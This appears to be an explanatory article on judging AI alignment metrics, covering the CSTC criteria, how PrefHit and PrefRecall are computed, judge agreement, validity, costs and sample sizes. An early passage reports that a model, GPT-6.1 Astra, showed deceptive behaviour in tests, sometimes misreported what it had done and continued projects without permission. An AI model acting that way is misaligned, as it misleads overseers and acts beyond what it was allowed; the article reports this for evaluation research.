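# How to evaluate a metric of AI alignment: cost, scalability, transferability and consistency

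## What an alignment metric is, and four properties asked of it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, which usually includes being helpful, telling the truth and avoiding harm. An alignment metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number meant to measure how well the model's behaviour matches what people want. Researchers use these numbers to compare training methods, and companies use them to decide which version of a model to release. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write a response to whatever a user types (the prompt). Nobody can read every response a model will ever give, so a metric works from a sample, and the result depends a good deal on who picks the sample and who scores it.

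A team with two versions of a model has to decide which is better aligned and whether either is safe enough to release. The better-aligned version may still not be safe enough. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task gets hard, but occasionally carried on with a project without asking permission. Whether the new version was better aligned than its predecessor depends on which behaviour one considers. OpenAI based its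 decision on a minimum standard rather than a ranking. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and a metric that only ranks versions cannot show whether any of them meets such a standard.

Before choosing a metric, the team has to name the target property, which is what the metric should measure, such as helpfulness or avoidance of harm. Psychologists call this the "construct", and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, applies the term to AI tests. (A benchmark is a standard set of test prompts with a scoring rule.) The team also needs a judge, the person or language model that scores or compares responses. Many metrics need gold labels as well, which are the answers or rankings treated as correct.

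Gold labels depend heavily on the target property. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reprints an entry from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with two responses to each prompt. The prompt asks how to get a free subscription to watch the NBA playoffs. One response explains that no free subscription exists and lists other ways to watch; the other recommends a streaming service with a free trial. The labels mark the first response as more helpful and the second as safer, although they also mark both as safe. A metric based on the helpfulness labels would therefore reward a different response than one based on the safety labels.

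### Scoring a response and ranking systems

In its plainest form an alignment metric is a share. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a theoretical paper on how later training undoes alignment, define an "alignment score" as

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\Big[\sum_{y} \mathbb{1}[(x,y) \in A]\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the distribution $p(x)$, $y$ is a possible response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that response, and $A$ is the set of prompt-response pairs that count as aligned. The score is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt and the model's response to it form a pair in $A$. To estimate it, one draws prompts, collects responses and has a judge pass or fail each one. If 170 out of 200 pass, the estimate is 0.85, with a margin of sampling error of about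 five percentage points.

Most of the difficulty is in defining $A$, because human preference or a judge model has to decide what belongs in it. Some is in choosing $p(x)$, because a score on prompts that nobody would type describes a situation that never arises. Even so, the simple share is by far the most common form of metric. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, which leave out how bad each failure is.

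A judge can be poor at judging single responses but passable at ranking whole systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating judges. Instance-level evaluation checks whether the judge's verdict on each item matches the human verdict. System-level evaluation aggregates the judge's verdicts into a ranking of models and compares it with the human ranking.

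*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports figures for both. Five language-model judges gave verdicts on 4,000 head-to-head contests among nine systems, for which human votes already existed. On single verdicts, the median agreement with people was weak, with a kappa of 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For the ranking of the nine systems, the study used Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how similarly two measures order the same systems. The median tau was 0.667, which means that the judge put six of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human ranking.

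Both figures can hold because aggregation cancels errors on single responses when they fall on both sides, though not when they all lean the same way. Aggregation therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement. The study set thresholds of 0.6 for kappa and 0.8 for tau in advance, and both medians fell short. One judge reached a tau of only 0.167, which means it ordered 15 of the 36 pairs wrongly.

### The main families of metrics

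A reward model learns from human preference data to give any response a numerical score. Averaging those scores over a set of prompts gives a fully automatic metric. Yang and colleagues note that researchers typically use one reward model for training and another for evaluation, because a system trained with a reward model has an unfair advantage when the same one is used to evaluate it.

Most other metrics are meant to approximate human judgment. Because human judgment is slow and expensive, many teams now use a language model as the judge instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions for such judges. In single scoring, the judge sees only one response and rates it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks A, B or a tie. In another format, the judge rates the response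 against a reference answer.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge finds one model's response better than another's. The judge can compare the two responses directly. Yang and colleagues instead have the judge score each response separately, and the higher score wins. Either way, the win rate describes a pair of models, so 60% against a weak opponent is a different result from 60% against a strong one.

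To measure safety, many researchers use harm classifiers, which are models trained to recognise toxic or dangerous text. OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API are two widely known examples. These classifiers are quick and cheap. Their scores look precise, but usually nobody has checked what a given change in score corresponds to. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve people's exposure to harm.

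Matching refusal keywords is an even cruder method. A program searches each response for words such as "sorry" and counts a match as a refusal. This costs almost nothing, but it can err in both directions, because a model may apologise and then give the dangerous instructions, or decline without using any word on the list.

Other metrics measure similarity to a labelled answer. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on machine translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text. PrefHit and PrefRecall, which Yang and colleagues introduce, also measure similarity. Roughly, they find which of several existing answers a model's response most resembles, and count how often those answers are at the top of the gold ranking.

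### The CSTC criterion

Yang and colleagues offer PrefHit and PrefRecall as a cheaper alternative to win rates, and in an appendix they set out four properties that guided the design. They call the list "CSTC", for cost-effectiveness, scalability, transferability and consistency. Their definitions are narrower than the words suggest:

- Cost-effectiveness means that when someone upgrades a model, or adds a new one to the comparison, only that model needs an evaluation. With win rates it would need a fresh contest against each of the others.
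- Scalability means that the metric copes with upgraded models, with additional models, and with prompts that have many candidate answers where most methods assume two.
- Transferability means that the metric works across subject areas and can also serve for a target property other than the original one. Their example is SaferHit, which applies PrefHit's rule to labels for the safer response.
- Consistency means that the metric's results agree with those of reward models and with BLEU and ROUGE.

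The first two properties overlap a good deal, since both involve upgrades and additional models. "Consistency" is the term most likely to mislead, because here it means agreement with other measures, whereas in ordinary speech a consistent measure is one that gives the same result when repeated.

Under cost-effectiveness, the list also mentions a "consistency of 0.98 with human annotations". This figure applies only to the part of PrefHit that scores how similar two texts are. Yang and colleagues compute the scores from a language model's numerical representations of the texts, and the scores correlated at 0.98 with human labels on a test set of 276 items. The correlation is useful evidence that the scores capture resemblance between answers, but it does not test whether a model whose answers resemble highly ranked ones is well aligned.

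CSTC is one group's list, not a standard. It appears in a preprint mainly about SeAdpra, a method for training models that answer questions on community forums. Yang and colleagues also designed the metrics that satisfy the list, so one should expect a good fit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) also has four headings: alignment detection, alignment quality, computational efficiency and robustness (whether a model stays safe under attack). That list is for judging alignment techniques rather than metrics, so the two don't really compete. Cost is the only heading they clearly share, though Yang and colleagues measure it in evaluations and Azmat and colleagues in seconds and gigabytes of memory.

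### Four tests for admitting a benchmark

A more useful list to set beside CSTC comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who needed benchmarks and had no new metric to promote. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The choice of benchmarks mattered because the agents would optimize hard for whatever scores they received. The researchers read roughly 25 raw examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and admitted it only if it passed four tests.

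Label correctness requires the gold labels to be accurate on the examples that Chen and colleagues read. Distinctiveness requires the benchmark to differ from others for the same failure in its domain, data-generation method, scorer or form of interaction, so that the suite doesn't measure the same thing repeatedly. Behavioural validity requires the responses to show the target behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the test. Runtime requires an evaluation to finish within about 30 minutes. When the full benchmark was too slow, they used a representative subsample, or a different judge that they had checked against the original grading.

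The runtime test is close to CSTC's cost-effectiveness, but it limits how long one evaluation can take, while cost-effectiveness depends on how many evaluations a new model requires. A metric could do well on one and badly on the other. The two lists otherwise have little in common. Only CSTC covers what happens as more models join a comparison and whether the scoring rule would work for another property. But it does not require anyone to check that the gold labels are right, or to read the responses to see what behaviour they contain. For someone who has to rely on the resulting number, those omissions seem more serious than the gaps in the admission tests.

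Consistency is also in some tension with distinctiveness. CSTC favours metrics that agree with existing ones, while Chen and colleagues reject a benchmark that duplicates what they already have. These criteria conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues compare how benchmarks work, not the scores they give. Two benchmarks with different data and different scorers can give closely matching scores and both be accepted. Their agreement is also more informative than agreement between similar benchmarks, because they have fewer flaws in common.

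Twenty-five examples is still a small sample. Even if researchers draw them at random and find every label correct, the true error rate could still be as high as one in nine at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading examples by hand is therefore a good way to find a broken benchmark, but it isn't enough to confirm that a benchmark is free of errors.

### Repeatable and wrong

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is repeatable, because it gives the same result when it measures the same thing again. But it lacks validity, which is the extent to which a score supports the claim people make from it, here "this is what I weigh". A keyword counter can have the same problem. If it is run twice on the same responses, it will report the same refusal rate, but both times it will count dangerous instructions that come with an apology as refusals.

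Researchers often call repeatability "reliability". In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link reliability to random error, which scatters repeated results, and validity to systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction. Yu and colleagues use "precision" and "accuracy", terms from measurement science, for much the same contrast.

The scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows correctly which of two people weighs more, and by how much, because the errors cancel. But it can be wrong about whether someone is under a fixed limit, such as the maximum load of a ladder. Similarly, the team can use a metric with a constant error to find out which model version is better, but not whether either is safe enough. Metrics rarely err by a constant amount, though. If one version apologises when it refuses and the other refuses without apologising,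 a keyword counter will miss more of the second version's refusals, and the ranking can be wrong too.

Repeatability still matters, because there is little hope of showing validity without it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the standard formula from psychological testing: the highest correlation a measure can show with a perfectly measured criterion is the square root of its own reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach about 0.63 at best. High reliability raises this limit but doesn't guarantee validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score again and again while missing part of its target. Repeatability is also easier to study than validity, since anyone can sample a model many times. That may be why most work on language-model judges has looked at reliability, and Chehbouni and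 colleagues consider the judges' validity underexplored. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds that results should hold across model versions as well as across reruns.

The four CSTC properties do not include validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. A metric can be low-cost, work for any number of models and apply to any labelled property while measuring the wrong thing. Consistency comes closest to validity because it tests whether a metric agrees with other measures of the same property, which measurement theorists call "convergent validity". Such agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that the other measures have already been validated. BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with a reference text, and a reward model is a stand-in for human preference. A metric that shares the errors of the measures it is compared with can agree with them and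 still be wrong.

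## Computing a metric step by step: PrefHit and PrefRecall

Yang and colleagues built PrefHit and PrefRecall for question-and-answer forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions, anyone may reply, and readers vote on the replies. The person who asked can also mark one reply as accepted. A question often has several answers, with some evidence of which ones people liked. Nobody has voted on the answer written by the model under test, so both metrics rely on its resemblance to the existing answers, which someone has to rank beforehand.

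Ranking the answers to a question is hard because someone has to decide how much the asker's acceptance, other users' votes and the answer's age should each count. In *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering*, from an earlier project with the same first author, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) counted the answers to about 597,000 Stack Overflow questions, mostly on the programming language Python. Just over 45% of the questions had two or more answers, and about 4% had five or more. In one of their examples, which has nine answers, the asker accepted one and other users gave the most votes to another. The accepted answer relies on a library that suits Python 2 but is out of date in Python 3.

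For the test set behind PrefHit's main results, a labeller, who may be a person or a language model, makes that decision by following a set of instructions. The labeller ranks five answers to each question by relevance and breaks ties by popularity. Popularity means votes adjusted for age, because older answers have had longer to collect them. Outdated code counts heavily against an answer. The resulting ranking is the gold order, and its first entry is the answer that a model's text should resemble.

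### From a generated answer to a score

The first step is to convert the model's answer and each forum answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with llm2vec, a tool that uses a language model. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The second step is to compute the similarity between the embedding of the model's answer and that of each forum answer. This is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The last step is to check whether the most similar forum answer is among the top $k$ in the gold order.

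PrefHit@k is the share of questions on which it is:

$$\text{PrefHit@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(x_i, R^i) \in G_i(k)\big], \qquad \Phi(x_i, R^i) = \arg\max_{j}\ \mathrm{Sim}(x_i, R^i_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $x_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $R^i$ is the list of forum answers to that question, and $G_i(k)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked of those answers. $\Phi$ picks the forum answer most similar to $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

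PrefRecall@k uses the $k$ most similar answers, written $\Psi(x_i, R^i, k)$, and asks what fraction of them belong to the gold top $k$:

$$\text{PrefRecall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|\Psi(x_i, R^i, k) \cap G_i(k)\big|}{k}$$

Yang and colleagues' printed formula appears to divide by 2 instead of $k$. This must be a slip or a leftover from a version with $k = 2$, because dividing by 2 would let the score rise above 1 when $k > 2$.

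Suppose a question has four answers, with these gold ranks and these similarities to the model's text:

| Forum answer | Gold rank | Similarity to the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| R2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| R3 | 4 | 0.58 |
| R4 | 3 | 0.69 |

The most similar answer is R1, but the gold order puts R2 first, so PrefHit@1 is 0 for this question. R1 is in the gold top two, so PrefHit@2 is 1. For PrefRecall@2, the two most similar answers are R1 and R4, and the gold top two are R2 and R1. They share one answer out of two, which gives 0.5. PrefRecall@3 is 1 because the three most similar answers are the same as the gold top three, and their order within the group doesn't affect the score.

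### The data and the main scores

Yang and colleagues made the dataset, StaCoCoQA, from the archives of Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow. They started with 24.1 million entries as of May 2024, kept those where the asker had accepted an answer and the question contained code, and ended with just under 10 million. Gold orders take a lot of work to make, so the test set has only 276 questions, all from the previous four years and chosen for being popular and concise. A score on them measures how a model handles popular questions and is weak evidence about obscure ones. Each model could write at most 128 tokens, or under 100 words of English, so longer answers stop in the middle.

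The main models compared are versions of Llama2-7B, an older open model with seven billion parameters. Without further training, it has a PrefHit@1 of 0.203. PRO and RRHF, two existing methods for training a model on ranked answers, raise that to 0.303 and 0.330, and the paper's own method, SeAdpra, raises it to 0.366. SeAdpra had hits on 101 questions and RRHF on 91, a gap small enough for sampling error to matter.

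SeAdpra's figure is also its best one. An appendix reports PrefHit@1 for six settings of a single weight in its training objective. The scores range from 0.283 to 0.366, and three of the six fall below RRHF's. Each score corresponds to a whole number of hits out of 276, so the group seems to have compared settings on the test questions. Unless RRHF and PRO could also have their settings chosen this way, the comparison favors SeAdpra.

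SeAdpra also has a subtler advantage because it trains on nearly the same criteria as the labels, so it ought to do well on them. It learns from the semantic content and popularity of forum answers, and the gold order ranks answers by relevance and popularity.

Pythia-2.8B scores highest among the models not trained on this dataset, at 0.337. Qwen2-72B, a newer model about 25 times as large, scores 0.321. Pythia's result, which Yang and colleagues call impressive, is weak evidence of good alignment because resembling a top forum answer may take much less ability than writing a correct one.

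 since resembling a top forum answer may take much less ability than writing a correct one.

Yang and colleagues also compared SeAdpra with PRO on eight other sets of Stack Exchange questions, on topics from cooking to politics. SeAdpra had a higher PrefHit@1 on all eight, by about two percentage points on average.

### Chance level

Llama2-7B's score of 0.203 is barely better than chance. With five answers per question, picking one at random would hit the top answer 20% of the time, giving about 55 hits compared with Llama2-7B's 56. Which forum answer the model's text resembled therefore had almost nothing to do with which answer ranked first.

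If each question has $M$ answers, PrefHit@k and PrefRecall@k both have a chance level of $k/M$, which is $1/M$ for PrefHit@1. For PrefRecall@k, each of the $k$ picks has a probability of $k/M$ of being in the gold top $k$, so the expected overlap is $k \times k/M$, and dividing by $k$ gives $k/M$. In the toy case, PrefRecall@2 was 0.5, which is the average score for random picking.

To compare scores from lists of different lengths, one can rescale them so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

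$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The eight topics show how much this can matter. Yang and colleagues give one list length per topic, so the corrections below assume that every question in a topic has that many answers.

| Topic | Answers per question | Chance level | PRO | SeAdpra | PRO, corrected | SeAdpra, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
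| Politics | 3 | 33.3% | 41.8% | 42.2% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 33.3% | 36.3% | 38.7% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Cooking | 5 | 20.0% | 35.3% | 38.5% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Music | 4 | 25.0% | 34.3% | 37.0% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Academia | 4 | 25.0% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Math | 6 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Code | 7 | 14.3% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Security | 6 | 16.7% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

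PRO's raw score is highest on Politics and sixth highest on Math, but after correction Math scores higher, at 0.16 against 0.13 for Politics. Chemistry drops from second place to last. The correction affects only comparisons and averages across topics. It can't change which of the two methods leads within a topic, because the chance level is the same for both.

A maximum of 1 is probably too strict, since even an excellent answer will sometimes happen to resemble the second-ranked one. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses a formula of the same form but measures both the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the score of a system with no information about the user's preferences, and the ceiling is the score of one with the user's complete profile. For PrefHit, an evaluator could ask experts to write new answers to the same questions and use the score of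 those answers as the ceiling.

### Reported figures that do not fit

PrefHit@1 is fairly easy to interpret, but some of the reported PrefRecall values are impossible with $k = 3$, which the text gives for all of them. Chemistry and Politics have three answers per question, so the top three include every answer and PrefRecall@3 must be 1, yet the reported values for PRO are 0.634 and 0.661. Academia and Music have four answers per question. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, so the score can't fall below 0.667, but PRO's values are about 0.60. Using $k = 2$ would make all these values possible and explain the 2 in the printed formula, though it would put PRO's Chemistry score slightly below the chance level of 0.667.

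The main StaCoCoQA table has a different mismatch. It gives SeAdpra a PrefRecall of 0.828, but the appendix lists the same number, for the same run, as PrefRecall@4. With five answers and $k = 4$, the overlap is always three or four answers, so the lowest possible score is 0.75 and the chance level is 0.8. The score therefore depends only on how often the answer least like the model's text is also last in the gold order. SeAdpra's score implies that this happens for 31% of questions, compared with 20% by chance.

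PRO's figure in the same column is 0.661, which can't be a PrefRecall@4 on lists of five because it is below that minimum. It looks more like a PrefRecall@3, whose chance level is 0.6. If so, the column mixes two metrics, and SeAdpra's apparent lead of 17 points disappears when the scores are corrected for chance, which gives about 0.14 for SeAdpra and 0.15 for PRO.

Two smaller oddities also cast doubt on the published numbers. The appendix reports PrefHit@3 for many versions of SeAdpra, and every value is below 0.55, although random picking from five answers would give 0.6. Either the model's answers resemble low-ranked ones more often than chance, or the column actually shows PrefHit@2. PRO's PrefHit@1, printed as 0.3025, isn't a possible share of 276 questions, since 83 hits would give 0.301 and 84 would give 0.304. Perhaps Yang and colleagues averaged several runs or tested PRO on a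 different set. None of this shows that the idea behind the metrics is wrong, but the published PrefRecall comparisons need to be recomputed before anyone relies on them.

### What a hit means

A hit means that the model's text resembles a highly ranked answer. Yang and colleagues removed parts of SeAdpra's training one at a time, and the results show how much popularity contributes to hits. Without the popularity signal, PrefHit@1 fell from 34.8% to 29.4%, the largest drop from any removal they tried, while BLEU, which measures shared wording, fell only from 17.4 to 16.6.

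In one StaCoCoQA entry, a programmer asks how to remove the title from the toolbar of an Android app. The top answer, with 628 votes, is one line of code, `getSupportActionBar().setDisplayShowTitleEnabled(false);`. Another answer, with 25 votes, contains the same line inside a longer block of set-up code. A model that wrote the correct line with some set-up code could easily score a miss because its text was closest to the 25-vote answer, even though its fix is identical to the top answer's.

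The opposite error, counting a wrong answer as a hit, is more worrying. If a model wrote the top answer's line with `true` in place of `false`, the title would stay on the screen. But because the text would differ by only one word, its nearest neighbour would almost certainly still be the top answer, and PrefHit would count a hit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether responses are factually correct. When the response is code, running it is a partial remedy.

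In the same thread, a user whose reply has 21 votes explains that the most upvoted answer didn't solve their problem, and offers a different fix. A model that proposed this second fix would score a miss, even if it helped many readers.

 A model that proposed this second fix would score a miss, however many readers it helped.

PrefHit and PrefRecall cannot show that a new answer is better than everything in the thread. The calculation always returns a nearest answer, even when none of the answers is similar. In the toy case, if all four similarities were 0.5 lower, the model's text would have little in common with any of the answers, but every score would be the same. For the same reason, nonsense scores around chance level rather than zero. Reporting the highest similarity next to each hit or miss would at least show which results reflect a real resemblance.

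PrefHit also scores a model on only one answer per question. Yang and colleagues generate that answer with beam search, which looks for a highly probable text, whereas a deployed model often samples and can give different answers to the same question. Huo, Wang and colleagues object in *HEAL* that evaluations of this kind overlook the other responses a model could have given. A model whose most probable answer resembles the community's favourite may still give bad advice one time in five when sampled, and this would not change its PrefHit@1.

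## What a metric costs as models are added

Some ways of computing a win rate require new comparisons whenever a model is added or changed, but others don't, including the one Yang and colleagues define. Their argument that PrefHit and PrefRecall cost less than win rates therefore holds only for some win rates. It also leaves out the cost of the gold labels, which someone has to make before the first model can be tested.

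### Counting the judgments

The cost of comparing $n$ models on $N$ prompts is roughly

$$C = F + nNg + Jp$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost, mainly for making gold labels and checking the judge against people. Generating one response costs $g$, and each of the $J$ judgments costs $p$. Every design needs the same responses, so the designs differ mainly in $J$.

With single scoring, the judge scores each response once, which takes $nN$ judgments. With a fixed baseline, the judge compares each model's response with that of the same reference model. Language-model judges can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. A fixed baseline then takes $2nN$ judgments. Comparing every model with every other gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of models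 and, with both orders, takes $n(n-1)N$ judgments.

With 500 prompts, and a baseline from outside the ten models, the counts are:

| Design | Ten models | Adding an eleventh | Upgrading one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scoring | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Fixed baseline, both orders | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 45,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Because of this growth, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) rejected pairwise judging for *SCAN*, a framework for profiling a model's strengths and weaknesses. With 21 models and 3,343 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders would take 1.4 million judgments, while scoring each answer on its own would take about 70,000. To make single scores more accurate, they first have the judge compare several sample answers to each prompt and draw up weighted criteria. This is done once per prompt, regardless of the number of models, so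 it belongs in $F$. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, adding the criteria and a baseline answer for reference raised accuracy from 57% to 70%.

### When win rates have to be redone

In Yang and colleagues' example, upgrading model A means rerunning its contests with B, C and D. This is correct for head-to-head judgments, because a verdict that the old A's answer beats B's is no evidence about the upgraded A's answer. Rerunning the three contests on their 276 questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, would take 1,656 judgments.

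But their own win rate compares scores that the judge gives to each response separately, so an evaluator can store and reuse them. After an upgrade to A, the judge scores 276 new responses, and the evaluator computes the win rates against B, C and D from the new and stored scores. PrefHit also needs one pass over 276 new responses, so it saves no evaluations compared with a win rate defined this way.

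Stored scores are comparable with new ones only if the judge stays the same. If a provider withdraws the judge model, or the team rewrites the judge's instructions, the team has to score everything again. The same is true of stored head-to-head verdicts.

Comparing each model with a fixed baseline removes most of the growth in judgments, even when the judge compares responses side by side, because each new model needs 1,000 judgments no matter how many models came before it. But once every new model beats the baseline on nearly all prompts, the win rates cluster near 100%, and the team has to pick a stronger baseline and rerun every model it still cares about. Tournament designs, which run only some of the possible comparisons, also reduce the number of judgments.

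PrefHit's advantage is that its $p$ is close to zero, because comparing embeddings costs almost nothing. Its $F$ is larger, however, because someone has to rank the forum answers to every question. If one ranking costs $L$, PrefHit costs $NL$ at the start, while single scoring costs $Np$ for each model, where $p$ is the price of one judgment. Leaving aside the cost of checking the judge, PrefHit becomes cheaper once the number of models exceeds $L/p$. With rankings at \$1 each and judgments at 4 cents, that happens after 25 models. With judgments at 0.02 cents, it takes 5,000 models, and few teams will test that many.

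The same fixed cost kept Yang and colleagues' test set small, which limits how precise its scores can be.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model scores a hit on any question with probability $h$. A hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, so the average is $h$, and the average squared distance from it is

$$h(1-h)^2 + (1-h)h^2 = h(1-h)$$

This is the variance for one question. Averaging over $N$ independent questions divides it by $N$, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured hit rate and the true one:

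$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{N}}$$

On 276 questions, SeAdpra has a PrefHit@1 of 0.366, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and RRHF has 0.330, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points. SeAdpra's measured lead of 3.6 points is smaller than that standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in RRHF's favour to nearly 12 in SeAdpra's.

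How large a test would settle the matter? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for model evaluations, gives a sample-size formula. For two models tested on separate sets of questions it becomes

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[h_A(1-h_A) + h_B(1-h_B)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap one hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For a gap of 3.6 points, $N$ comes to about 2,700 questions per model, ten times what Yang and colleagues had. With 276 questions, a real gap of this size would show up as significant only about one time in seven. The requirement also grows with the square of precision, so detecting half the gap takes four times as many questions.

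### Using the same questions for both models

Yang and colleagues tested every method on the same questions, and an analysis that uses this fact needs fewer of them. Some questions are easy for both models and some are hard for both. In a paired analysis, one subtracts the two scores question by question, and every question where both models hit or both miss gives zero. If $b$ is the share of questions on which only SeAdpra scores a hit and $c$ the share on which only RRHF does, the lead is $b - c$ and its variance per question is

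$$b + c - (b-c)^2$$

When the models' successes are unrelated, the paired variance equals the unpaired variance, so pairing gains nothing. The paired variance gets smaller as the models succeed and fail together more often.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that on many tests the paired variance is close to $h(1-h)$, which is half the unpaired figure for two similar models. By that rule of thumb, the comparison would need about 1,350 questions, shared by both models, instead of 2,700 for each. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8, and that also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. This evidence all comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so the saving may differ for a preference metric.

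A paired test probably wouldn't make SeAdpra's lead over RRHF significant. Under the same rule, the two methods would disagree on a little over 60 questions, with SeAdpra winning about 36 and RRHF about 26, a split that could easily arise by chance. If they disagreed on only 20 questions and SeAdpra won 15 of them, the same ten-hit lead would just reach significance. The main results give only total scores, so readers can't tell which case applies. Yang and colleagues could easily publish a hit or miss for every question, which would let anyone run the paired test.

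Adding prompts helps less when they resemble each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test gives about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Similarly, if a safety test consists of many paraphrases of a few harmful requests, the team pays to judge every paraphrase but can learn much less from the tenth than from the first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures small changes in a model's behaviour, treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit for this reason. It also cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

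Comparing more models also takes a larger sample. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would declare about two pairs different. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. One of its methods divides the 5% by 45 at its strictest step. By the formula above, keeping the same power then takes roughly twice as many questions. CSTC's cost argument leaves out this growth, which also raises PrefHit's cost because every extra question needs another gold ranking.

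### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Human judgments vary widely in price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowdworkers \$416 to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for \$28, about a tenth of a cent each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate legal work written by a language model, and values their time at \$48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or about \$16 each. That figure is an estimate, because much of the work was unpaid.

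The price of a model judge depends on how much text it reads and writes. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, recommends reporting the number of items, the calls per item, the input and output tokens, the price of each, and an allowance for retries. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices of \$15 and \$75 per million input and output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, and \$0.10 and \$0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, a comparison in which the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 costs 4.5 cents with Claude and less than a thirtieth of a cent with Gemini. All 45,000 comparisons among ten models would cost about \$2,000 with Claude or about \$12 with Gemini.

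The growth that worries Yang and colleagues hardly matters when the design costs \$12. It would be prohibitive with lawyers at \$16 a judgment, because the same design would cost about \$700,000.

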